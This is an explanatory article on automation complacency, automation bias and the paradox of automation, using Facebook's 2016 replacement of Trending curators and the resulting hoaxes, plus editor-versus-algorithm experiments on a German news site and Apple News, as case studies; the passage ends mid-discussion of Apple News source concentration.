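# Automation Complacency and the Paradox of Automation: What Goes Wrong When Algorithms Replace Human Editors

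## Terms, and two ways automation can change errors

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants, so that people miss its failures or catch them late. The paradox of automation is that a more capable machine tends to leave people less able to step in when it fails. Both ideas belong to human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and now come up in arguments about news, where programs do some of the work editors used to do.

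Suppose a website shows its readers the ten most discussed stories of the hour. At first an editor reads each candidate story and throws out the hoaxes. Later the company hands the list to a program that posts the ten most shared stories. (Facebook made roughly this change to its Trending list in 2016.) The list now updates in seconds and draws on far more stories, but it also includes any hoax that enough people share. Whether the list contains more mistakes than before and whether it contains different kinds of mistakes are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other.

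### Automation and the human in the loop

Automation is a machine or program doing a task, or part of one, that a person did or could do. The program that picks the ten stories is an example, and so is a phone that finishes a half-typed word. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) define it similarly in *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*. Other definitions are narrower. *Automation* (2003), part of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, limits the term to functions that a human formerly carried out. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, says a widely accepted definition comes from the researcher Charles Billings, who described automation as controlling a task without human intervention. These narrower definitions fit news badly, because a program that summarises every story on a site may do work that nobody there ever did, and a program that proposes a headline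 for an editor to approve depends on human intervention.

Automation also comes in degrees. Gawron reprints a ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

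A human in the loop is a person who must act or approve before an automated decision takes effect, such as an editor who has to press "publish" on a headline that a program wrote. On the scale this means level 5 or lower. Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the editor is too busy to look, the headline is held back at level 5 but published at level 6. Many writers use the phrase more loosely, for almost anyone who works near an automated system. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) stress how many roles such a person might have, and they want regulators to choose among those roles deliberately. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control.

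### Errors of the machine and errors of the person

A false positive is an item that a system wrongly flags, as when a spam filter blocks a job offer. A false negative is an item that the system should have flagged but didn't, such as a hoax that passes a news site's filter. Designers can usually trade one for the other. For example, a stricter filter stops more hoaxes but also blocks more true stories that sound odd.

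The rarer hoaxes are, the larger the share of a filter's alarms that are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming stories are hoaxes, and a filter flags 90 per cent of the hoaxes and 5 per cent of the genuine stories. It flags 90 hoaxes and 495 genuine stories, so about 85 per cent of its alarms are false, and an editor may soon stop opening them. In a 1997 article on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called such neglect "disuse". They blamed it largely on designers who balanced false alarms against misses without considering how rare the event to be detected was.

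Omission and commission errors are mistakes that a person makes while working with the machine. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a sub-editor leaves "there" where the writer meant "their" because the spell-checker didn't underline it. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt or wrong advice, as when the sub-editor accepts the spell-checker's suggestion to replace a councillor's correctly spelled surname with an ordinary word. A false negative by the machine can therefore lead to an omission error by the person, and a false positive can lead to a commission error. The person can still avoid both, which is the reason for having a human checker.

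Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking the other available evidence. For example, a driver may follow the satnav into a closed street, past a sign marking the closure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Its description covers both overlooking problems and following bad advice.

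Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. An editor who supervises the automatic list has become complacent if they stop opening its stories because last month's were fine, while the program still lets through a hoax most weeks. Someone who never checks a pocket calculator by hand is behaving sensibly, and an editor who spends less time checking a reliable system may be too.

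Researchers disagree on where complacency ends and bias begins. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link missing advice to complacency and incorrect advice to automation bias, which would give each kind of human error its own cause. A review article, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias. It treats complacency and bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. The review's position seems safer, because an editor can miss a hoax either by not looking at the list or by taking the lack of a warning as proof that the list is clean.

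Other usage is even looser. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes complacency only by its consequence, a general expectation that the technology will work, but that expectation does no damage by itself if the person who holds it keeps checking. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) switches from "automation bias" to "automation complacency" in a single passage as though they were the same thing.

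The paradox of automation, which goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that as automation becomes more capable, human contributions become rarer and more critical, and people become less prepared to make them. *The automation paradox at work* (2015), a blog post by someone who writes production scripts for a newspaper, describes an example. The scripts make the page files, set the weather forecast and fix common problems in reporters' copy, and the staff rely on them to get the paper out every day. If the page script fails an hour before printing, someone who may not have built a page for a year has to build them by hand. Deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that exercised it, is one part of the paradox. The other is that the failure happens when the stakes are highest.

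### Removing a checker and weakening one

Automation can let errors through in two ways. In the first, an organisation removes the person who checked, or tells them to check less, and the errors they used to catch reach the public. This happened at the website with the ten stories when it replaced its editor with a share count. In the second, the person still checks but does it less well. For example, an editor may still approve every story but, after six months without a hoax, only glance at each one.

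Strictly, complacency applies only to the second route, because it describes how a person watches a machine. Popular accounts use the word for both routes, and call a company complacent for dismissing its editors. The company may well have trusted its program too much, but dismissing the editors was a manager's decision, perhaps made after weighing the risks against the savings. Research on how attention drifts does little to explain that decision.

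Parasuraman and Riley made a similar distinction. They used "misuse" for over-reliance by the people who work with automation, and "abuse" for designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effects on human performance. The match is imperfect because their "abuse" mostly concerns operators who remain, doing whatever the machine leaves over. They also observed that abuse can promote misuse. If a manager cuts five editors to one, the remaining editor has more stories than anyone could read and ends up skimming them.

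The two routes differ in whether a careful person in the same post could have caught the error. An error came by the first route if the post no longer existed, or if the instructions, the workload or a lack of authority ruled out a proper check. It came by the second if the person had the time, information and authority to catch it but missed it anyway. If an editor with a quota of ten seconds per story misses an error, it came by the first route, because the quota rules out a proper check even though the organisation chart still shows a checker.

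Having no human checker and having one who has stopped looking can lead to the same result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision becomes in effect automated when the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. The remedies still differ, because a company with no checker can appoint one, while a company whose checker has stopped looking may gain little by adding a second person in the same role. Having a checker can also make the machine worse. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly when they assume that a human will catch its faults.

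### What an editor does, and gets wrong

How much the loss of a checker matters depends on what the checker did. A popularity measure counts clicks, shares or mentions, and so records that people are paying attention to a story. An editor who vets the story does several other things:

- The editor verifies it, by ringing the police station or looking for a second outlet with reporting of its own.
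- The editor judges the source, and gives a court document more weight than a website that appeared last week.
- The editor recognises satire. A share count rises in the same way whether readers laughed at the story or believed it.
- The editor merges duplicates. When forty outlets report one earthquake under forty headlines, a bare count may list it three times, or split its total so that it never makes the list.
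- The editor notices what is missing, such as a flood that few people have shared because the power is out where it happened.
- The editor answers for the result, so that a reader with a complaint can reach somebody who can explain the choice and correct it.

Software can do part of an editor's job. It routinely groups duplicate reports, and a site can give it a list of trusted sources. Problems arise when a company replaces an editor with a popularity count and assumes that the count does the whole job. Hornbæk and colleagues describe a common strategy, "maximum automation", in which designers give the machine every task it can do and leave people whatever was too hard or too expensive to automate. If the company then dismisses those people, the hard tasks don't get done.

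Human editors also make errors. They are slow, and a true story may wait an hour in the queue while readers go elsewhere for it. Two editors may treat the same story differently, and so may one editor at nine in the morning and at midnight. Personal slant affects which stories they consider important, often without their noticing. A small team can cover only so much, particularly in languages that nobody on it reads. A share count applies one rule to every story at any hour, but the designers' choice of what to count and the habits of the people who share stories also introduce slant.

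### Why a count of errors misleads

Replacing editors with a program may raise, lower or not change the number of errors, but that number alone is a poor guide to the harm. If *n* is the number of errors of one kind and *h* is the average harm each one does, the total number of errors is the sum of *n* over all kinds, and the total harm is the sum of *n* × *h*. If a program removes many minor errors but adds a few serious ones, the total number of errors can fall while the total harm rises.

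Reach is the easiest part to quantify. Suppose ten local news sites have 5,000 readers each, and each site has its own editor, who makes two mistakes a week that every reader sees. That is 20 mistakes a week, and readers see a mistake 100,000 times. If a single program supplies all ten sites instead and makes four mistakes a week, each of which appears on every site, the number of mistakes falls by 80 per cent, but readers see a mistake 200,000 times. Even the fall in mistakes is open to dispute, since four mistakes on ten sites could also be counted as 40.

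Gawron cites a 1990 literature search by Kjellén and colleagues, which concluded that automated production tends to bring fewer but more severe accidents. That finding is about old factory machinery, where accidents were severe partly because of the physical energy stored in the plant. For news, it is only a reason to look at the severity and frequency of errors separately.

The total number of errors can also stay the same while different people are harmed. Twenty false positives harm the writers and publishers whose genuine stories disappear, while twenty false negatives harm the readers who believe the hoaxes and any real person falsely accused in one.

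Automation can also make errors repeat. An editor who misjudges one satirical story may well recognise the next, but a program that can't detect satire will make the same mistake with every popular piece of satire until someone changes the program. Such regular errors are easier to find than scattered ones, and a single fix can end them, whereas ten editors' lapses can't all be fixed at once.

Repairing an error requires a person who notices it and has the authority and means to undo it. In a count of errors, a wrong story that an editor withdraws in ten minutes adds as much as one that stays up all weekend. The count may also become less reliable when a company dismisses its editors. Editors who reject hoaxes are often the people who record them, so the company may log fewer errors the following month because fewer people are looking.

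## Facebook's Trending list before and after its editors were removed

Trending was a short list of popular news topics that Facebook showed in the top right corner of its website from 2014 to 2018. Contract journalists, whom the company called curators, vetted the topics and wrote a line or two about each. On Friday 26 August 2016 Facebook dismissed them and made the list more automatic. By Monday morning the list included a false report that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly.

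Facebook announced in May that it was dropping several of the curators' checks, and it still had people approving topics after August. The usual account, that Facebook replaced people with an algorithm and got fake news, leaves out both facts.

### How a topic got onto the list

The fullest account of the original process is the letter that Facebook (2016) sent on 23 May 2016 to Senator John Thune, chairman of the US Senate's commerce committee. A Facebook vice president, Osofsky, in *Information About Trending Topics*, had given a shorter one earlier that month. Together they describe five steps:

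1. A program worked out the subjects of Facebook posts and looked for any subject that many more people were posting about than a short time before. From mid-2014 it also scanned the headlines of news sites, from the Wall Street Journal to the Drudge Report, to pick up breaking stories sooner.
2. A curator confirmed that the topic matched a current event. People post "#lunch" around noon every day, for instance, and that isn't news.
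3. The curator wrote a short description, using facts that at least three outlets had reported from a list of more than a thousand, and gave the topic a category such as sports or science. Facebook called the list Media 1K.
4. The curator compared the topic with the leading stories at ten large outlets, among them BBC News, Fox News and the New York Times. If five of them led with it, the curator marked it "national", and if all ten did, "major". Either mark made the topic likelier to appear. Curators had used a third and stronger mark only for the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels.
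5. A second program chose which of the approved topics to show each user, based on things like the user's location and the pages they had liked.

Curators rejected about 40 per cent of topics according to Osofsky, and up to half according to the letter to Thune. Two-thirds of the rejected topics had no real event behind them, and most of the rest were duplicates or had too few sources. When curators rejected a topic, they set a timer, usually for about 24 hours, and the team reviewed the topic again if people were still posting about it when the timer ran out. The guidelines also let curators reject a topic because it came from a hoax source, which Facebook described as rare.

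Curators also corrected the program's mistakes. When someone in Australia found a towelette from Malaysia Airlines, whose flight MH370 had disappeared, the program proposed the topic "Western Australia", and a curator changed it to the name of the flight. More seriously, the program missed Ferguson, the Missouri town where the shooting of the teenager Michael Brown had set off protests. It detected sudden increases in volume but not subjects that stayed at a very high volume for a long time, so curators added Ferguson by hand. Quartz's *Leaked documents show Facebook's trending stories are often hand-picked by humans* cites a Guardian report that criticism over Ferguson had led Facebook to back away from a purely algorithmic list in 2014.

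The checks were looser than a summary makes them sound. According to the letter, curators needed three listed outlets only to state a story without attribution, so a story with fewer could apparently still run with an attribution. Osofsky wrote as though every description needed three. The Awl's *If You Trend It, They Will Click* quotes an instruction from a leaked version of the guidelines to assume that every pending topic was a real event "until proven otherwise". Until July 2015, curators also had to reject a topic if none of the first twelve posts about it came from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified account. Facebook ended that requirement more than a year before it removed the curators.

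### The accusation of bias

On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published a former worker's claim that colleagues had "routinely suppressed" stories of interest to conservative readers. Reuters' *Facebook 'Trending' Topics Bias Report Sparks Social Media Fury* (2016) noted that the report drew widespread comment at once. Thune wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the next day. On 12 May the Guardian published the leaked guidelines. Vice's *Facebook Just Released Its Current Trending News Guidelines* (2016) reported that Facebook released the current version within hours.

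Facebook then analysed more than 3,000 decisions that curators had made over the previous 90 days. It classed topics as liberal or conservative according to the politics that people posting about them had declared on their profiles. Curators had accepted, boosted and set aside liberal and conservative topics at virtually identical rates. They had approved topics that were popular across the political spectrum more often than either.

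The company also reviewed more than 600 decisions on subjects named in press reports. Curators had accepted Ted Cruz as a topic more than 160 times and Mitt Romney more than 40 times. They had left out the Conservative Political Action Conference on its first day in 2016, which Facebook attributed to their accepting at least 15 other topics about the Republican primary that day. Facebook concluded that there was no evidence of systematic political bias, but it could not exclude "isolated improper actions or unintentional bias".

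These findings are evidence against a policy of suppression, though they come from the accused company. They are weaker evidence about what individual curators did. The 90 days began in early 2016, and at least one of the former curators who spoke to Gizmodo had left in mid-2015. Facebook also couldn't reconstruct reliable logs from before December 2014. Even within the 90 days, equal acceptance rates could hide a bias. If the conservative topics that reached the queue were on average better sourced than the liberal ones, a fair curator would have accepted a higher share of them, so equal rates would mean a bias against conservative topics. The bias would favor conservative topics if they were worse sourced.

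A former curator told Digiday that 90 per cent of the team identified as liberal. If a story came from an outlet that a liberal reviewer might find less credible, such as Breitbart, the team wanted more sources for it. It is hard to tell whether that was bias, because editors routinely judge sources and may have good reasons to trust one outlet less than another. A Breitbart reader would still see suppression if a story appeared late or never, and nobody could distinguish suppression from ordinary editorial judgment using only a log of accepted and rejected topics.

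The old rules could also have disadvantaged small outlets even if the curators were unbiased. Facebook conceded that the test it dropped in July 2015 may have delayed or kept out some topics that major news organisations didn't cover. A true story that only a few small conservative sites had reported would have failed that test.

### What Facebook took away in May

Facebook told Thune that it had already given the team refresher training and that it would oversee the team more closely. It also promised to remove several of the curators' tools. Stretch, Facebook's general counsel, lists them in his public summary, *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics*: the Media 1K list, the list of news sites whose headlines the program scanned, the list of ten leading outlets, and the importance levels that depended on those ten.

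According to a footnote in the letter, curators had been able to set a topic aside because its source was "unreliable". They had rarely done so, and the investigation had found no explicit political bias when they did. Facebook removed this option anyway because it gave curators more discretion than the company had intended.

Facebook announced on 23 May that it would stop using its lists of outlets, three months before it dismissed the editors. The decision was a response to the charge of bias. The announcement was in the future tense, so curators may have kept using the lists for a while. BuzzFeed News' *Here's Why Facebook's Trending Algorithm Keeps Promoting Fake News*, published that autumn, contrasts the dismissed editors' use of listed outlets with the guidelines of the team that followed, which could easily give the impression that Facebook dropped the lists when it dismissed the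 editors.

By late August, the curators had probably been working for some weeks without an approved list of outlets or permission to call a source unreliable. They could still read the stories, look for other coverage and write the descriptions themselves. FlowingData's *Sans human, Facebook's Trending Topics algorithm faired poorly* (2016) quotes Nick Statt of the Verge, who wrote that Facebook had been "slowly stripping away the human element" for months.

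### The change of 26 August

Facebook announced in *Search FYI* that people would no longer write descriptions of topics. Users would see only a topic, such as "NASA", and the number of people talking about it. If they hovered over or clicked on the topic, they would see a news story that a program had selected, with an excerpt from it. People would still confirm that each topic matched a real event.

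The announcement didn't mention dismissals. Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news* broke the news of them the same day, reporting that the whole editorial team, 15 to 18 people on contract through an outside firm, were told at 4pm to leave the building by 5pm. Gizmodo's *Facebook's Trending News Is A Total Mess* gives the number as "at least 15". Lichterman (2016), writing for the Nieman Foundation at Harvard, gives 26, which Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*, quoting the Atlantic, breaks down into 19 curators and seven copy editors. The lower counts may leave out the copy editors, but the 19 curators alone would still exceed Quartz's upper figure of 18.

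Engineers took over, according to Quartz. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Eliminates Human Trending Topic Editors And Replaces Them With An Algorithm* quotes a Facebook spokesperson who spoke more vaguely of a team with "operations and technical skill sets". Facebook already had reason to doubt the new version. The blog post *How Facebook's trending news feature went from messy to disastrous* (pbokelly, 2016) reproduces part of a Slate article in which a contractor described tests on employees and a sample of users. According to the contractor, their feedback was overwhelmingly negative. They complained of missing context, and the list had misspelled headlines and wildly wrong counts of how many people were discussing a topic.

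Accounts of what the new reviewers had to do don't quite agree. Lichterman quotes guidelines that made them responsible for "accepting all algorithmically detected topics that reflect real-world events". The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors* reports that they had to accept a topic if it had at least three recent articles from any source, or one recent article and five related posts, and that they did not vet the links. BuzzFeed News, however, reports that reviewers had to check whether the headline of a promoted article was clickbait, a hoax or "demonstrably false", though a Facebook spokesperson told it the work was closer to quality assurance than to editing. Facebook may have added that check after the first embarrassments, or the guidelines may have had separate tests for topics and headlines.

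On any of these accounts the new team had less to do and less freedom to say no. Quartz's *Here's how Facebook's automated trending bar probably works* describes engineers whose job was to remove mundane topics like #lunch, which is close to the leftover work that Bainbridge thought automation would leave to people. Facebook had taken the original process apart in two stages:

| Step | Early 2016 | Announced 23 May 2016 | From 26 August 2016 |
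|---|---|---|---|
| Finding topics | Sudden rise in posts, plus headlines from news sites | Sudden rise in posts only | Sudden rise in posts only |
| Confirming a real event | Curators | Curators | New reviewers |
| Corroboration | Three outlets from Media 1K | Media 1K dropped | Three recent articles from any source, or one article and five posts |
| Judging the source | Curators could reject an "unreliable" one | Ground removed | Accounts conflict on checks for hoaxes |
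| Description | Curator writes it | Curator writes it | Program takes an excerpt from an article |
| Extra prominence | By coverage in ten outlets | Dropped | None |

### Why the Megyn Kelly story passed

The false story began as three paragraphs on the site Conservative 101, which called Kelly a "closet liberal" and claimed that her colleague Bill O'Reilly was about to have her removed. The only news source it cited was a Vanity Fair article about Fox's efforts to keep her when her contract ran out, and Vanity Fair hadn't reported any dismissal. A second site, National Insider Politics, then reworked the post, and a third, Ending the Fed, copied a block of the second site's version. All three used the same headline. Gadgets 360's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*, a Washington Post reprint, traces this chain and notes that the third version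 was full of typing errors.

The program chose the third version as the top article about Kelly. Anyone who hovered over her name read that Fox had thrown out a "traitor" for backing Hillary Clinton. The topic was on the list by Sunday evening and disappeared at about 9.30 on Monday morning, New York time. The article collected 200,000 likes, according to an Atlantic figure quoted by Pixel Envy.

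According to the Post, a reviewer had to accept a topic if it had at least three recent articles, or at least one recent article and at least five related posts. The three copies alone met the first condition. Facebook told the Post that the story "met the conditions for acceptance at the time" because it had enough relevant articles, and that a second review had found it inaccurate.

Three reports are good evidence only if the reporters worked separately. Suppose each newsroom has a 5 per cent chance of printing a false story. If three newsrooms check it independently, the chance that all three print it is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If two of them copy the first, the chance is 1 in 20, the same as for a single newsroom. The new rule counted copies as independent reports, so anybody with three websites could satisfy it. The old rule, which counted only outlets on Facebook's Media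 1K list, did not guarantee independence either, since established outlets also copy each other. That autumn, the journalism institute Poynter (2016) observed that traditional media were picking up fakes from Facebook. But three obscure sites would not have counted under the old rule unless Facebook had put them on the list.

The other half of the new rule, which required five related posts, was even weaker. A topic reached the queue because unusually many people were posting about it, so it would hardly ever have fewer than five. If the phrase meant ordinary posts by users, a single article from any source was enough in practice. That would exclude #lunch, which has no article behind it, but not a hoax, which always has one.

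After August, a reviewer could also approve a sound topic and, with it, a false article, which no count of articles would have prevented. "Megyn Kelly" was a reasonable topic that weekend, because the Vanity Fair article was real and people were discussing her future at Fox. A curator could have accepted the topic and written a line about her contract, but would first have had to find out why people were talking about her, and so would probably have discovered that she still had her job. According to the Post, the old team could also reject the article that the program had picked if it was biased, clickbait or irrelevant.

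Facebook's statements complicate this, because they suggest that a person may have looked at the story and believed it. Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016) reported that Facebook told CBS News its editors had mistakenly thought the story legitimate. According to Fortune (2016), the company said that the story met the criteria but that someone should have flagged it as fake. These statements give some support to each of two explanations. Either reviewers already had a duty to catch hoaxes and the time to do it, and one of them made an error that a more careful colleague could have avoided, or they had only the numerical rule and the reviewer did as instructed.

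Removing the topic from Trending did little to stop the story from spreading. Poynter found at least five Facebook pages that shared versions of it in September and October, after Facebook had acknowledged it was false. One post on 10 September drew 13,000 reactions and 2,700 shares, while the Washington Post's correction had 1,500 reactions and 829 shares. None of the false posts carried a warning. Trending was a small part of Facebook, and its curators could not have controlled what people posted elsewhere on the site.

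### The Washington Post's audit

To find out whether the Kelly story was a single accident, the Post logged every news story that appeared in Trending on four accounts, during working hours, from 31 August to 22 September 2016. It found five stories that were "indisputably fake" and three that were "profoundly inaccurate", or about one bad story every two weekdays over 17 weekdays. These don't include the Kelly story, which had disappeared two days before the log began.

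Some of the false stories were easier to catch than others. On 8 September the list promoted an article about magical new iPhone features from a site with "fakingnews" in its address. Within a week of the 9/11 anniversary it carried a report about the Buffalo Bills from SportsPickle, a well-established satirical site. Anyone who opened these links and read the site's name could have caught them. Others were harder to catch. A story from 31 August claimed that a Clemson University administrator had thrown a praying man off campus, and somebody had to check with the university to disprove it. On 9 September a tabloid story claimed that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a controlled demolition.

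The Post warned that its results were not conclusive. Facebook personalised the list, so four accounts could not show everything that users saw, and nobody logged the evenings or weekends. The paper therefore probably missed some hoaxes. The article also doesn't give the number of stories in the log, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the eight bad ones.

Besides hoaxes, the Post saw press releases and links to the iTunes store trending as news. A few days after the change, a Gizmodo reporter found Beyoncé in the politics section for an appearance at an awards show, while the science and technology section held a single story about a tropical depression. Curators used to assign these categories by hand. Many reports also mocked the topic "McChicken", which led to a video of a man having sex with a sandwich. According to the Associated Press, Facebook responded that the topic broke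 no policy and that any trending topic that reflected a real event could appear on the list.

### Did removing the editors cause the hoaxes?

Removing the editors probably let more hoaxes through, but the evidence is weaker than the usual account suggests because nobody carried out a similar audit while the curators were there. Former curators, who knew the work well but had just lost their jobs to the new system, thought they had been keeping hoaxes out. One told the Post that the fake stories were "beyond predictable" to anyone who knew how the product worked. Another, Adam Schrader, told Digiday in *'A petri dish of bullshit'* that he had vetted stories for accuracy.

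Reporters' attention shifted at the same time, from political bias in Trending in May 2016 to hoaxes by September. A satirical story that slipped past a curator on a quiet day in 2015 might have gone unnoticed, but it would have made the news in September 2016. The supply of false stories may also have changed because the presidential election was approaching. That autumn, BuzzFeed News reported that 38 per cent of posts on a group of highly partisan conservative pages, and 19 per cent on liberal ones, contained false or misleading content.

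Even if hoaxes did become more common, Facebook had changed both the staff and the rules for checking topics on the same day. To separate the effects, it would have had to try the old staff under the new rule, or the new staff under the old one. Experienced journalists would also have had to accept "Megyn Kelly" if they had been told to accept any topic with three articles. Engineers told to open each link and reject satire would have stopped the stories from SportsPickle and the fake-news site, though they might have had more trouble with Clemson University. At least some of the stories, then, got through because the staff lacked an instruction to look at the source, which any literate person could have followed.

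The nearest thing to an experiment was the summer of 2016, when the curators were still in place but Facebook had announced the end of the outlet lists. No one seems to have counted the hoaxes that reached the Trending list between June and August. If they stayed rare, that would suggest that the curators' own judgement had mostly kept them out, whereas an increase would make the loss of the outlet lists look more important.

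The case is also a poor example of automation complacency, though people often use it as one. Complacency means checking a machine's output less closely than it deserves when one could have checked it properly. Showing that here would require knowing how long reviewers spent on each topic, what they opened, and whether their attention declined over the weeks. The records that Facebook and the press made public show instead that managers set a lower standard and topics that met it went through. The reviewer who reportedly believed the Kelly story may have been careless, but the list had been running in its new form for only two or three days, which is little time to develop too much trust in a machine.

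### Scale, discretion and the end of Trending

Facebook gave two sensible reasons for the change. The first was scale. In 2016 Trending was mainly for people who used Facebook in English, with small tests in Spanish and Portuguese. Writing summaries by hand in every language would have required a team of journalists for each, and Facebook said a more automatic process would let it cover more topics and reach more people. The second reason was the feedback it had received earlier that year. Facebook said it had always hoped to make the change, and the feedback led it to do so sooner.

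The second reason was that the team would make "fewer individual decisions about topics". This answered the complaint made in May. Critics could see a political choice whenever a curator judged a source, whereas a rule that counted articles from any source treated Breitbart and the New York Times alike. The rule also helped true stories that only small outlets had covered. In the language of filters, Facebook accepted more false negatives (hoaxes on the list) in return for fewer false positives (genuine stories that curators wrongly kept off it). That preference is understandable, since false positives had just caused the company political trouble.

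Facebook still lost more than it gained by dismissing its curators. Its own investigation had found no systematic bias, so they had probably wrongly rejected few stories. By late May it had given them refresher training and promised closer oversight, which might have dealt with isolated cases, but it dismissed them three months later. The new process still depended on human judgement. Social Media Collective's *Facebook Trending* (2016) had pointed out in May that people design the algorithm, people decide what counts as a trend, and people try to game it with their next posts. Kate Starbird, a researcher at the University of Washington who studies online rumours, told BuzzFeed News that Facebook was assuming the public would be more comfortable with a biased machine than with a biased person.

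Adam Mosseri, then a Facebook vice president, said the company was working on filters like the ones that caught hoaxes and parody in the main News Feed. The researchers BuzzFeed News interviewed doubted this would be enough. Kalina Bontcheva, who led a European project on the truth of social media posts, expected an algorithm to catch hoaxes that resembled earlier ones but struggle with new kinds. She also predicted that if Facebook did build software to remove hoaxes, people would accuse it of bias, and the company would face its original problem again.

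In January 2017 Facebook changed how it identified trending topics. Until then, according to Cathcart in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending*, a topic could trend because of heavy engagement with a single post or article. The new system counted how many publishers were posting articles about the same topic and measured the total engagement with those articles. Facebook also put a publisher's headline under each topic and used signals from News Feed, such as users' reports of fake stories.

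This restored a form of corroboration eight months after Facebook announced the end of Media 1K, with a program counting the publishers. It should have stopped a hoax that appeared on only one site. It might not have stopped the Kelly story, which three publishers had carried. Cathcart doesn't say how many publishers a topic needed or whether the program could recognise copied stories.

The same update ended personalisation by interest, so everyone in a region saw the same topics. This would have made an audit much easier, because one account could show what the whole region saw. It also meant that a hoax that got through would reach everyone in the region, whereas before it might have reached only users whose interests it matched.

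Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. Hardiman explained in *Removing Trending From Facebook* that people had found it less and less useful and that it accounted for under 1.5 per cent of clicks to news publishers. CJR's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018) suggested that the controversies also contributed. Despite the promised expansion, Trending was available in only five countries when it closed, the same number as in April 2017. Neither Cathcart nor Hardiman gives a figure for false stories, so it isn't possible to say whether counting publishers reduced them.

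## Editors and algorithms compared on the same news

Facebook changed the staff and the rules of its Trending list at the same time, so the episode is little evidence of how well people and programs do the same job. Other news services have let editors and algorithms choose from similar material. The algorithms mostly got more clicks, and some spread readers' attention over more articles. None of these comparisons checked whether the articles were true.

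### The fourth slot on a German home page

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, describe an experiment that ran on a large German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. The site had more than 20 million visitors a month, earned most of its revenue from advertising and had no paywall. Its home page was a vertical list of about 80 articles, and an editor chose their order.

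Each time someone opened the home page, a random draw decided which version they saw. One version kept the editor's order. The other kept the editor's first three articles but let an algorithm move any of the rest up to fourth place. It typically moved an article up ten places. Regular readers saw both versions over the weeks, so the researchers could compare each reader's behavior under the two.

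The algorithm followed a method that Google engineers had published for Google News, and it was designed only to get a click on the fourth article. It sorted articles into fine-grained categories and estimated how likely the reader was to click on an article in each category, based on what everyone was currently reading and what this reader had clicked on before. For a new reader it used only the general trend, and it gave more weight to personal history as that built up.

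Over all visits, the fourth slot got 1.1 per cent fewer clicks under the algorithm than under the editor. But when the researchers compared each reader's visits with one another, the algorithm got about 4 per cent more. The two results probably differ because the within-reader comparison leaves out people who came only once, about a fifth of the sample, and the algorithm had no data on them. So the usual summary, that the algorithm beat the editor, holds for readers who come back. Even for them the gain was small. The slot drew about 27 clicks per 1,000 visits, so 4 per cent is roughly one more click.

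The algorithm's performance relative to the editor also rose steeply with the number of earlier visits a reader had made, which the average does not show. The editor did better for readers with up to three earlier visits, and the algorithm pulled ahead at around five. At 50 visits its lead was 18.5 per cent, and more data after that added little. Readers whose tastes were close to the average were easier to predict than those with unusual tastes.

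The researchers tested whether people simply like being given something personal. They showed 1,413 German internet users a mock home page with a random story in fourth place, which was labelled "Recommended for you", labelled as the editor's choice, or left unlabelled. The labels made no difference to clicks, which suggests that the gain on the real site came from matching stories to readers.

### New readers, sudden news and a bug

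The editor did relatively well on days of surprising news. Claussen and his coauthors looked at unexpected turns in Germany's coalition talks in early 2018, and at days when German athletes won Olympic gold medals. On those days the algorithm's choices drew fewer clicks on politics and sport respectively. More generally, the algorithm's advantage shrank on the 20% of days when demand for some category of news was unusually high. The program updated its predictions once a day, while an editor could respond to breaking news without waiting for click data.

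Experienced editors did better against the algorithm than inexperienced ones, according to *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?*, a Carnegie Mellon press release on the published study (2023). The results for "the editor" are therefore averages over people of different ability.

The code used in the experiment had the year fixed as 2017, so on 1 January 2018 the program began looking for personal data from January 2017, which didn't exist. For six days it worked from December's data, and its clicks fell to 11 per cent below the editor's. Readers with long histories were less affected. Nobody noticed the fault in that time, perhaps because the fourth slot still showed a real article and the page looked normal.

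In the *Management Science* version of *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate from their experimental results that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13 per cent. They did not test such a combination, which would presumably have the editor select news for new readers and the algorithm select it for regular ones.

### Apple News and its two lists

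Apple News allowed a different comparison because its app showed an edited list and an automatic one on the same screen. A team of editors picked the Top Stories, and an algorithm picked and ranked the Trending Stories beneath them. In *Auditing News Curation Systems*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2020) first checked whether Trending Stories varied between users, which would have made the list hard to audit. They gathered what a crowd of real users saw and used simulated users ("sock puppets") to test different locations. They found minimal personalisation and no adaptation to location, then collected both lists for two months.

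Their measures describe where the stories came from. Concentration is the share of a list that its biggest sources supply, and evenness is how equally the sources share it. A count of sources can miss both. If ten publishers supply ten stories each, the top three supply 30 per cent of the list. If three of them supply 25 each and the other seven share the remaining 25, the top three supply 75 per cent, though there are still ten publishers.

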